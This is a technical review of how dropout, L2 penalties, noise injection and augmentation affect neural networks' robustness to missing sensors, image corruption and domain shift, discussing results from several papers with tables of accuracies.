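The conditions exclude some common failures. A fault that hits all sensors together breaks the independence condition. Plain deletion doesn't meet the conditions either, because the surviving sensors don't read higher when one dies, so the factors average less than 1. Standard dropout at p = 0.2 scales up the surviving inputs by 25% during training, so they are larger than the inputs the model receives when a sensor dies. Training without this rescaling removes the mismatch.

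Blanchet and colleagues also suggest setting the dropout rate p proportional to 1/√n for n training examples, so that four times the data halves the rate. That rule guards against overfitting, but someone who expects a fifth of the sensors to fail has a reason to keep p near 0.2 however much data there is.

### Why noise is a different problem

Dropout multiplies, and most noise adds. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, connect the two with a simple identity. If noise changes an input from x to x + ε, its contribution to the next layer becomes

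w(x + ε) = w(1 + ε/x) · x

which is the same as multiplying the weight by 1 + ε/x. For x = 2 and ε = 1 the factor is 1.5, well within the range that dropout covers at p = 0.5. For x = 0.01 it is 101, and for x = 0 there is no such factor at all.

Dropout multiplies values by random factors, so a black pixel (value zero) stays black and an inactive hidden unit stays inactive, whatever the dropout rate. Noise at the input can turn the pixel grey and activate the unit. Trinh and colleagues prove a bound for the loss on corrupted inputs that contains an L2 term as well as a term for multiplicative disturbances, which fits the idea that dropout and an L2 penalty protect against different risks.

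Training for missing inputs can still help against independent noise when the inputs are redundant, because it spreads the weight across them, as an L2 penalty does. With the eight sensors, this reduces the noise variance in the output to about 12% of what it would be if the model relied on one sensor.

### Sensor dropout on real recordings

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) tested robustness to missing sensors and to noise separately. The task was to detect events in recordings from seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole, and vibration sensors on machinery, all converted to eight channels. During training, sensor dropout set each channel to zero with probability 0.2, but always kept at least one and did not rescale the channels that remained.

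The main network, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output heads so that it can keep working if some of its parts fail. Kurosawa trained it with and without sensor dropout and compared it with three simpler networks, all trained with sensor dropout. The scores are AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random recording that contains an event above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. In the last column, the added noise has about three times the power of the signal.

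| Network | Sensor dropout | 4 of 8 sensors lost | 7 of 8 sensors lost | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | No | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| CEPHALON | Yes | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Yes | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | Yes | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

Every network scored at least 0.99 on clean recordings, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain these results. Within CEPHALON, sensor dropout greatly improved robustness to both missing sensors and noise, even though training included no added noise. Switching off all but one branch and one head at test time lowered the score under heavy noise only from 0.899 to 0.853. Kurosawa concludes that the robustness to noise comes mainly from sensor dropout and only secondarily from the redundant parts.

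The two simpler convolutional networks handled four missing sensors slightly better than CEPHALON did, but under heavy noise they were barely better than guessing, even though they used the same sensor dropout. Sensor dropout alone was therefore not enough to make a network robust to noise. Kurosawa suggests that sensor dropout interacts with CEPHALON's more expressive early layers.

Another possibility is that CEPHALON's training also switched its branches and heads off at random, a form of internal dropout that the simpler networks lacked. Disabling the branches at test time can't undo what the network learned from losing them in training, so the experiment may understate the role of this dropout.

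The scores under noise are averages over three draws of the test noise, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Kurosawa retrained the networks. Kurosawa also trained the simpler networks only with sensor dropout. Training them without it would show whether it gave them any protection against noise.

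## How do they compare with noise-based training on corrupted data?

Dropout makes image networks more accurate on corrupted images, but mostly by making them more accurate on all images. Training with AugMix or strong Gaussian noise raises accuracy on corrupted images by much more than the change in clean accuracy would predict. There is little evidence about L2 penalties, because the main comparisons left the penalty at a default value or gave every network the same one.

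### Noise with its own trainable weights

Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, set out to build a regulariser for robustness rather than for clean accuracy. Their method, NINR, adds one extra input to a layer. For each training example, this input is a random number ε with mean zero and variance s², unrelated to the answer. It reaches the units of the next layer through trainable weights vⱼ, so a unit's weighted sum zⱼ becomes

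zⱼ + εvⱼ

In a convolutional network, NINR adds a trainable pattern v, the same size as the image, to each input, and ε sets how strongly it is added. The network can learn to reduce this noise by shrinking v, whereas in training on noisy images the noise stays equally strong throughout. At test time, ε is zero.

For small noise, the same second-order expansion that describes dropout's penalty gives an average increase in loss of

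½s² vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to z. In a finite batch, the noise also leaves a random push that shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking v or by lowering the curvature H, which measures how sharply the loss bends as z changes. Noise in the pixels raises the loss through the same H, so a network with less curvature should also cope better with noisy images.

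Levi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, a linear network with one input x of variance 1, a first weight w₀ and a second weight w₁. The correct answer is Mx, and the noise enters between the two weights. The average loss is

½(w₁w₀ − M)² + ½s²v²w₁²

The second term is an L2 penalty on w₁ with coefficient λ = s²v². NINR therefore resembles an L2 penalty that starts strong and fades out as training shrinks v.

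How this plays out depends on the strength of the noise. Taking only the noise term, each step of gradient descent gives

v ← v(1 − ηs²w₁²) and w₁ ← w₁(1 − ηs²v²)

With very weak noise, v drifts at random and the network trains as usual. With moderate noise, v shrinks steadily, which Levi and colleagues call the decay phase. For η = 0.05, s² = 2 and w₁ = 1, v shrinks by 10% per step.

Stronger noise makes each step overshoot. If s² = 50, w₁ = 1 and v = 0.1, the first step multiplies v by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so v changes sign and grows. Within two steps, the noise term in the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.90. Meanwhile, the penalty pulls w₁ down, and once ηs²w₁² falls below 2, v starts to shrink again. After five steps, w₁ is 0.67 and the noise term is 0.02. Levi and colleagues call this the catapult phase because the loss rises sharply before it settles in a new place. In their full networks, the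 ordinary weights also grew at first. With still stronger noise, the network never recovers and learns nothing.

This small model explains the course of training but not the gain in robustness. It ends with v = 0 and w₁w₀ = M, so it computes the same function as a network trained without noise and responds to a corrupted input in the same way. Any gain has to come from larger networks, which can fit the training data in many ways, so the early penalty can lead training to a solution with less curvature.

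### Noisy pictures of clothing

Levi and colleagues tested NINR on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a fully connected network and a convolutional one. They added noise to the test images according to

x → √(1 − σ²) x + σδ

where δ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. At σ = 0.4, noise makes up 16% of the variance of a standardised pixel. The competitors were an L2 penalty with λ = 0.0005, dropout with p = 0.5, and ordinary training on images corrupted by the same formula. NINR came in four versions, with noise at the input only or at every layer, and with a noise strength from the decay or the catapult phase.

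As σ grew, networks trained with NINR kept more of their accuracy than those trained with L2 or dropout. Noise at the input in the catapult phase gave the most robust networks of both types. Networks trained on images corrupted at σ = 0.4 did about as well as NINR on test images with that amount of noise, but they paid for it on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

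| Training | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| L2 penalty | 89.9 | 92.2 |
| Dropout | 88.3 | 91.0 |
| NINR at the input, decay phase | 89.1 | 91.0 |
| NINR at the input, catapult phase | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| NINR at all layers, decay phase | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| NINR at all layers, catapult phase | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Corrupted images, σ = 0.2 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| Corrupted images, σ = 0.4 | 85.5 | 84.1 |

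The L2 penalty gave the highest clean accuracy in both networks. The version of NINR most robust to noise had clean accuracy 1.5 to 2 points lower than training with no regulariser, so better clean accuracy can't explain its advantage on noisy images. Levi and colleagues expect longer training to close this gap in clean accuracy.

The ranking is less clear when the shift isn't noise. Levi and colleagues also trained networks on the MNIST digits and tested them on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. All the networks scored about 97% or 98% on clean MNIST digits. On USPS, the accuracies in per cent, with intervals of two standard deviations, were:

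| Network | Dropout | NINR at all layers, catapult phase |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 87.5 ± 1.2 | 83.3 ± 1.4 |
| Convolutional | 83.8 ± 4.6 | 89.7 ± 2.0 |

Dropout beat noise-based training by about four points in one network and trailed it by about six in the other. Both differences are larger than the variation between runs would explain, so the better method seems to depend on the architecture. Under adversarial attack, dropout held up best when the attack took a single step along the gradient, and NINR did best when the attack repeated the step.

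NINR can be used alongside the standard regularisers. For CIFAR-10, Levi and colleagues added it to a network that already had dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.4 and an L2 penalty of 0.0001. In the decay phase, adding NINR improved the network's accuracy on noisy images. In the catapult phase, the network would have needed more than 500 passes through the data to match the others on clean images.

### The trouble with default baselines

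The comparison on clothing images is uneven. Levi and colleagues took the L2 and dropout strengths from reference implementations designed for accuracy on clean images. They tested each baseline at one setting, but tested four versions of NINR with noise strengths suited to each network.

The default penalty is far too weak to give the protection against noise that an L2 penalty can provide in theory. In linear regression, the best L2 penalty for σ = 0.4 noise of this kind is λ = σ²/(1 − σ²), or about 0.19, which is some 380 times the default. A deep network would probably not train at all with a penalty that strong on every layer, but many values between the two could be tried.

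The default weight decay may also be too slow to remove unused weights that could amplify noise. With a learning rate of 0.05 and λ = 0.0005, an unused weight loses 0.0025% of its size per step. Levi and colleagues stopped training when a network reached 98% accuracy on its training images. If that took 50 passes of 281 steps each, the weight would still have 70% of its starting value, compared with 3% after the full 500 passes.

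The stopping rule also gives more training to methods that slow down learning. Catapult-phase networks needed more passes than the others to reach a given accuracy, so they differ from the baselines in length of training as well as in noise. The experiment compares NINR with the L2 and dropout settings people usually choose rather than the best-performing ones, so it doesn't show whether a tuned L2 penalty would have beaten NINR.

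### A dozen kinds of noise, all tuned

Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader comparison in *Navigating Noise* and tuned every method. They covered 13 kinds of noise in inputs, activations, weights, gradients and labels, counting image augmentations such as AugMix as kinds of noise. AugMix applies several random chains of image operations to a photograph and blends the results.

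They first tuned the learning rate and L2 penalty of a network without noise. With both values fixed, they searched for the best settings of each noise method, using 50 trials per method. They scored each trial by its log loss on held-out clean data. Log loss penalizes a wrong answer more when the network is confident in it. Finally, they retrained three times with the winning settings.

Their hardest image task was TinyImageNet, with 200 categories of small photographs. They tested each network on clean images, on 19 types of corruption at five severities, and on black-and-white sketches of the same categories. These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

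| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 54.2 | 75.7 | 89.6 |
| Gaussian noise on the input | 53.3 | 75.1 | 89.3 |
| Dropout | 43.3 | 69.3 | 87.6 |
| Cropping and mirroring | 39.7 | 67.7 | 85.9 |
| AugMix | 42.5 | 61.6 | 83.1 |
| AugMix, cropping and mirroring | 37.2 | 58.2 | 82.5 |
| The same with dropout added | 37.4 | 58.7 | 83.5 |

Dropout removed 10.9 points of error on clean images, 6.3 on corrupted images and 2.0 on sketches. Its benefit shrinks as the test images differ more from the training images. AugMix did about as well on clean images, removing 11.7 points, but it removed more than dropout did on corrupted images (14.1 points) and sketches (6.5 points).

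Dropout's absolute gain declines partly because the network has fewer correct answers to begin with on harder images, recognising only one sketch in ten. In relative terms, the gain was roughly constant: dropout raised the share of correct answers by 24% on clean images, 26% on corrupted ones and 19% on sketches. AugMix raised it by 25%, 58% and 62%, so it helped most on images unlike those the network had trained on.

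Comparing effective robustness, the improvement on corrupted images beyond what the improvement on clean images predicts, leads to the same conclusion. Cropping and mirroring are ordinary augmentations that aren't designed to imitate corruption, so they provide a rough reference for that prediction. They lowered the error on corrupted images by 0.55 points for every point gained on clean images. At that rate, dropout's clean gain predicts a 6.0-point reduction in error on corrupted images, close to the actual 6.3. AugMix's clean gain predicts a reduction of 6.4 points, but the actual reduction was 14.1. The rate is a crude estimate because it comes from only two networks, but the same calculation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also puts dropout within about a point of the predicted value and AugMix eight to eleven points above it.

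Ferianc and colleagues also trained a network to estimate how far an image had been rotated. Dropout didn't reduce the error on clean or corrupted images. On corrupted images, the mean squared error was 0.14 with dropout and 0.13 without. AugMix also left the clean error unchanged but cut the corrupted error to 0.07. The researchers had removed rotation from AugMix for this task, so the improvement didn't come from AugMix rotating the training images.

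One objection to AugMix is that its image operations may resemble the test corruptions. Ferianc and colleagues added the sketches partly for this reason, since AugMix doesn't turn photographs into sketches. AugMix still led dropout by 4.5 points on the sketches, down from 7.7.

In the last two rows of the table, adding dropout to AugMix, cropping and mirroring raised the error slightly on all three kinds of test image. On corrupted images, it also raised the error by about one point for CIFAR-10 and the Street View house numbers, and made no difference for CIFAR-100. Hernández-García and König likewise found that dropout and weight decay added little on clean images when augmentation was used. However, the combination of dropout and augmentation used the dropout rate that had worked best alone. When Ferianc and colleagues tuned all three together on TinyImageNet with the same budget of 50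 trials, the result was slightly better on clean images and 2.5 points worse on corrupted ones than the tuned pair without dropout.

### Tables and text

There is no standard benchmark of corrupted tables, so Ferianc and colleagues made their own. They added noise to the columns, multiplied the columns by random factors or set some entries to zero. They tested a plain network on five classification tasks. The error rates, in per cent, were:

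| Dataset | Clean, no noise | Clean, dropout | Corrupted, no noise | Corrupted, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 35.7 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Toxicity | 47.1 | 56.9 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| Abalone | 43.3 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Students | 65.4 | 71.7 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
| Adult | 15.5 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 |

Dropout helped on only one of the five, and adding Gaussian noise to the inputs changed the error on corrupted data by no more than 0.2 points for any of them. On Toxicity, the dropout networks varied by 15 points between runs, so the exact size of the harm there is uncertain.

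The near-identical clean and corrupted columns show how mild these corruptions were. To make sure the corruption didn't change the correct answer, Ferianc and colleagues weakened it until a simple classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training row, still gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. At the highest severity, each entry in the Adult data had about a 3% chance of going missing, and each entry in the Wine data had a 0.16% chance. In Kurosawa's experiments with sensor dropout, by comparison, half or more of the sensors failed.

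The dropout in this comparison also acted only on hidden units. The theoretical case for dropout is strongest when it is applied to the inputs and inputs are later missing, which these tests barely cover. They are better evidence on whether dropout improves small tabular networks in general, and it usually did not.

Ferianc and colleagues' method of choosing settings may have made dropout look worse. On Toxicity, dropout cut the log loss on clean test data from 4.85 to 1.03 but raised the error rate by ten points. Choosing settings for low log loss favors such a result, because less extreme confidence can lower log loss even when more answers are wrong.

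Dropout had mixed results on regression tasks. Compared with training without noise, it lowered the mean squared error on corrupted rows from 0.16 to 0.09 for yacht resistance, raised it from 0.15 to 0.18 for Boston house prices, and barely changed it on two other datasets. On a fifth dataset, wine quality, a few extreme predictions dominated the average. The error was 29.4 without noise and 17.0 with dropout, but the standard deviations between runs were 25.7 and 13.9.

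Ferianc and colleagues found no suitable way to corrupt text, so they tested language tasks only on clean data. Dropout changed the error rate by less than a point in three of four combinations of network and dataset, and raised it by 3.5 points in the fourth.

### What a tuned comparison can still miss

Every network in the study, including the one labelled "no noise", had a tuned L2 penalty, so the "no noise" row is in effect the L2 baseline rather than an unregularised network. The study therefore measures what dropout or AugMix adds to a tuned L2 penalty. It can't show what the penalty itself contributes on corrupted data, because no network was trained without it.

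Keeping the penalty fixed can also hold dropout back. Dropout and an L2 penalty both limit overfitting, so the best penalty for a network with dropout may differ from the best one for a network without it. Another experiment by Ferianc and colleagues suggests that this mattered. They took the learning rate, L2 penalty and noise settings tuned on one dataset and used them on another. The table compares error rates on CIFAR-100, in per cent, with settings tuned on CIFAR-100 itself and with settings carried over from CIFAR-10:

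| Training | Clean, own settings | Clean, carried over | Corrupted, own settings | Corrupted, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 44.7 | 41.0 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| Dropout | 41.5 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 56.4 |

Dropout did ten points better on clean images with the borrowed settings than with the settings tuned for the task. Its log loss on the clean test images was also lower, 1.24 against 1.71, even though the search had used log loss on validation data to choose the tuned settings. Either 50 trials weren't enough to find a good dropout rate, or the learning rate and penalty that suited the noiseless network didn't suit dropout. In both cases, tuned baselines can still perform noticeably below their best.

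Using settings from another dataset can also make dropout less effective. On TinyImageNet, the settings from CIFAR-100 reduced dropout's gain on clean images from 10.9 points to 2.9, and its gain on corrupted images from 6.3 points to 1.9. A paper that compared a new method with dropout at these settings would understate how much dropout helps with corruption.

### Why Gaussian noise failed here and worked elsewhere

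On TinyImageNet, Gaussian noise on the input looked almost useless, adding only half a point on corrupted images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. The last column leaves out the three noise corruptions, because training on noise directly prepares a network for them.

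| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five smaller values of σ | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Worst-case noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |

Training with simple Gaussian noise raised accuracy by ten points on the full benchmark and by almost five on blur, weather and digital corruptions, which were absent from training. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points, so the gains are almost entirely in robustness.

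Differences in noise strength explain much of the disagreement. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, Rusak and colleagues found the best σ to be about 0.5, which is higher than the 0.38 of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. At σ = 0.5, about a third of mid-grey pixels turn fully black or fully white. Ferianc and colleagues searched only up to 0.1, and on a logarithmic scale, so half of the range lay below about 0.003. If the effect of noise is proportional to its variance, as it is for small noise, σ = 0.1 has one twenty-fifth of the effect of σ = 0.5.

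A wider range alone might not have helped, because the search scored each setting on clean data. In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, the best noise level made the network very slightly worse on clean images. Choosing the noise level by clean accuracy would therefore have led to no noise, or a negligible amount, and missed the ten-point gain on ImageNet-C. The same problem affects dropout and L2 whenever the best strength for corrupted data differs from the best strength for clean data, as it does in the linear models.

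Rusak and colleagues avoided this by choosing σ according to accuracy on ImageNet-C. Tuning on the test data makes their result somewhat optimistic, but the bias from choosing among nine values is probably small compared with a gain of ten points. A more important difference is that they could use corrupted images to set the strength of the noise, which someone who doesn't know what corruption to expect can't do.

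The way noise is added also matters. Levi and colleagues found that training on noisy images lowered accuracy on clean images by up to seven points, and concluded that such networks learn the noise. Rusak and colleagues saw almost no drop, probably because half of each batch stayed clean and the network had already been trained on clean photographs. Their results were worse when they trained with noise from the start. They attribute earlier groups' findings of little or no transfer from Gaussian noise to other corruptions to such differences in training. One of those groups had used much stronger noise, and another had added noise to every image, with a strength drawn at random for each.

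The benefit of training with Gaussian noise varies a lot between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% under frosted-glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelated images, and from 53% to 62% on heavily compressed ones. It fell from 46% to 44% in fog and stayed at 39% with changed contrast. A likely reason is that strong noise hides fine detail, so the network has to recognise objects by coarser features, which survive blurring and compression. Fog and low contrast weaken those coarser features, so training with noise doesn't help.

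Rusak and colleagues also replaced Gaussian noise with the worst noise they could find. They trained a small generator network to produce noise that made the classifier err as often as possible, while training the classifier to label the noisy images correctly. The generator had to treat each pixel independently, so it couldn't draw misleading patterns. For a typical image, the amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake rose from about 0.10 per pixel for the ordinary network to 0.19 after Gaussian training and 0.35 after worst-case training. Yet on corruptions other than noise, worst-case training gained only 0.6 points over Gaussian training.

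Unrestricted adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 29.1%, ten points below the ordinary network, and its accuracy in fog from 45.8% to 5.8%. The benefits of well-chosen weight decay in adversarial training are therefore weak evidence of how weight decay affects accuracy on blurred or foggy images.

AugMix still did better on corruptions other than noise, with 50.4% against 47.1%, and it also raised clean accuracy. Some of its operations may overlap with the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues note that one, which reduces the number of colours in an image, looks much like JPEG compression. They matched AugMix only by combining a version of worst-case noise, in which neighbouring pixels could vary together, with photographs repainted in random artistic styles. This reached 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 74.1%.

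Rusak and colleagues didn't test dropout or vary the L2 penalty, so these numbers don't show how the standard regularisers compare with Gaussian noise on ImageNet. A fair comparison would tune the dropout rate, the penalty and the noise level on the same corrupted images. Researchers could use ImageNet-C's few extra corruptions, such as speckle noise, which don't count towards the score, and then compare the methods on the main 15. Neither Levi and colleagues nor Ferianc and colleagues tuned the baselines on corrupted images.

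### Noise on the weights and selective dropout

Trinh and colleagues agree that training on one kind of corruption can help with others, but in their tests it reduced accuracy on clean images. Their alternative, DAMP, perturbs the weights instead of the images. At each step, it multiplies every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation s. It computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, then uses that gradient and ordinary weight decay to update the original weights. It also splits each batch into parts and gives each part a different set of factors, which provides several draws per step without extra computation.

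DAMP is closely related to dropout. In a linear model, DAMP's random factors give the prediction a variance of s² Σ wⱼ²xⱼ². Dropout on the inputs gives the same expression with p/(1 − p) in place of s², so s = 0.2 corresponds to a dropout rate of about 0.04. In a network with many units, the two methods differ because dropout sets a unit's output to zero for every unit that receives it, while DAMP perturbs each connection separately.

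Trinh and colleagues report that DAMP improved accuracy on corrupted images across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and that combining it with augmentation improved robustness further. They also used DAMP to train a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from scratch on ImageNet with only basic augmentation. Its error on clean images was 23.7%, about the same as the 23.9% of Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50. Vision transformers usually need heavy augmentation to reach that error rate, so DAMP is evidently a strong regulariser. But dropout's results on TinyImageNet show that better accuracy on clean images doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness.

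DropConnect, an older form of weight noise, did less well in tests by Ferianc and colleagues. It sets individual weights to zero at random, which also amounts to multiplying them by random factors. It lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 61.5% to 59.2% but had no effect on TinyImageNet. Ferianc and colleagues held the L2 penalty fixed and chose its rate on clean data, which may have limited DropConnect as it did dropout and Gaussian noise.

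Trinh and colleagues also show that adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing method, is roughly DAMP with the most harmful factors instead of random ones. Finding those factors takes a second gradient computation, so each step needs twice as much compute.

Informative Dropout, a method from 2020, sets units to zero as ordinary dropout does, but it drops some units more often than others. It estimates how much each small patch of an image differs from the patches around it, then drops units that respond to repetitive patches, such as an even stretch of fur or sky, more often than units that respond to an edge. This is meant to make the network rely less on texture and more on shape, which ordinary dropout can't do because it drops every unit with the same probability.

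## Do they help when the data come from a new domain?

Dropout and weight decay usually help on a new domain about as much as one would expect from their effect on clean data. The main exceptions come from fine-tuning, where the pretrained network already has features that it could not learn from the new training set. Very heavy dropout and decay towards the pretrained weights have both improved accuracy on new domains during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned network is not always better than the unchanged pretrained network.

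### What clean accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on several datasets of unaltered photographs and video frames that differ from the ImageNet test set. Among the 78 standard models, accuracy on the ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of that test set (r² = 1.00). It also predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes (r² = 0.95).

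In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models and to other kinds of data, such as satellite images from later years. They also varied model size, regularisation and optimisation on CIFAR-10. These changes affected where models fell along the line, but the models all stayed close to the same line (R² = 0.99).

A regulariser that only raises clean accuracy should therefore raise shifted accuracy by the amount the line predicts, which can be a large gain even though its effective robustness is zero. Miller and colleagues fit their lines after converting each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose shifted accuracy is always 0.5 below clean accuracy on this scale. Raising clean accuracy from 84% to 90% then raises shifted accuracy from 69% to 78%. The gap narrows from 15 points to 12,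 but effective robustness is still zero.

Good results on artificial corruptions don't change this forecast much. Among the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more data helped most consistently, but at best it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Augmentation did better when the images changed in style. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and a model trained with AugMix and a second augmentation method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. This fits AugMix's earlier lead over dropout on sketches.

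The linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy doesn't hold for every shift. One exception is Camelyon17, where a network classifies tissue images as tumour or normal at a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. A regulariser could therefore greatly raise or lower accuracy there without noticeably changing clean accuracy.

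CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web, is a bigger exception. It can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the task, by finding the caption that fits best. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a large CLIP model had 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet and 73.4% on average across five natural shifts, far above the line for ordinary ImageNet models. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered its average across the shifts to 68.6%. A regulariser used during fine-tuning could therefore help by preserving robustness the model already has.

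### Plain training on DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight training methods designed for domain shift with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training domains. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, including PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. They repeated this for every domain, method and way of choosing settings, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, and the other eight methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

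"Plain" training here included tuned regularisation. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. The dropout rate before the last layer was 0, 0.1 or 0.5. On the five datasets not based on MNIST, the weight decay coefficient ranged from 0.000001 to 0.01. They trained with Adam, so this "weight decay" was probably an L2 penalty.

Plain training also beat the best previously published result on each of the four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, for example 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. All nine methods went through the same search over dropout and weight decay, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed. It does show that a carefully tuned baseline can remove most of the advantage of a method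 designed for new domains.

### Which data should choose the settings?

Someone preparing a network for an unknown domain has no data from it with which to tune the dropout rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the missing one. The third uses images from the test domain itself, which a real user wouldn't have. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

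| Data used to choose settings | Plain training | Eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 to 67.2 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 61.1 to 64.7 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.2 to 69.4 |

Comparing scores from different rows can exaggerate a method's advantage. The best method in the last row, tuned with access to the test domain, scores 69.4%. That is 2.4 points above a plain baseline tuned on the training domains, but the baseline comes within 0.5 points when it has the same access. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

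Much of the difference between the rows comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a digit predicts its label differently in each domain. Without it, access to the test domain raises the accuracy of plain training by 1.2 points instead of 1.9, and choosing by leaving out training domains lowers it by 0.8 points instead of 3.2. The remaining benefit of access to the test domain varies widely between datasets. On Terra Incognita, which contains camera-trap photographs of wild animals, choosing on the test location raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, but on Office-Home, which contains pictures of household objects in four styles, choosing on the test domain made no real difference.

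Validation accuracy on familiar domains is often a good enough guide to accuracy on new ones. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports this for several fine-tuned image networks, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0001 gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on both familiar and new domains, whatever the learning rate.

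The same approach can fail badly with CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it with two learning rates that produced ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. Increasing the learning rate from very small to moderate improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under shift by 8. The starting point probably explains the disagreement. CLIP starts out unusually robust, so it has more robustness to lose than an ordinary pretrained network, and the settings that fit ImageNet best are often those that move it furthest from its starting point.

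There is little direct evidence on weight decay in language tasks. *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context* (2023) tested six decay values on a model that labels the meaningful parts of words. Decay made no significant difference on familiar documents. On unseen kinds of documents, accuracy was 74.6% without decay, 73.7% with a value of 0.01, and about 75.1% with the best value, 0.75. I wouldn't read much into that half-point gain, because the 0.01 setting lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

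### Fine-tuning with very large dropout

Ordinary training tends to discard redundant features, because gradient descent keeps a feature only if it reduces the training error beyond what the other features already achieve. If a network can identify every dog in its training photographs by fur, also learning the shape of the ears doesn't reduce the error further. The network may then fail to recognise a dog in a pencil sketch that shows the ears but not the fur.

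Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, try to keep such redundant features by dropping most of the others during training. They apply dropout with p = 0.9 to the last representation, the set of features that feeds the final linear layer. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these features, so only about 205 remain each time the network processes an image, each multiplied by ten. When the fur features are missing, as they often will be, the network has to use the ears.

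They leave the earlier layers without dropout. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and the last representation is the final total. Masking a unit in that representation therefore removes what every block contributed to it.

Zhang and Bottou used four of the DomainBed datasets, fine-tuning on three domains and testing on the fourth. They compared large dropout with ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and with averaging the weights of several networks into one. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by accuracy on familiar domains. These are the average accuracies on the new domains, in per cent, for ResNet-50 and for ViT-L, a large vision transformer:

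| Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Weights averaged over one run | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| Ensemble from one run | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| Ensemble of six runs | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| 90% dropout | 74.0 | 71.4 |

With ResNet-50, dropout beat plain fine-tuning on all four datasets, with gains ranging from 1.2 points on PACS to 2.9 on Terra Incognita. With ViT-L the gains were smaller, and there was none on Office-Home. Adding an ensemble to dropout raised the ResNet-50 average only from 74.0% to 74.6%, so dropout seems to provide most of the benefit of ensembling and some benefit of its own.

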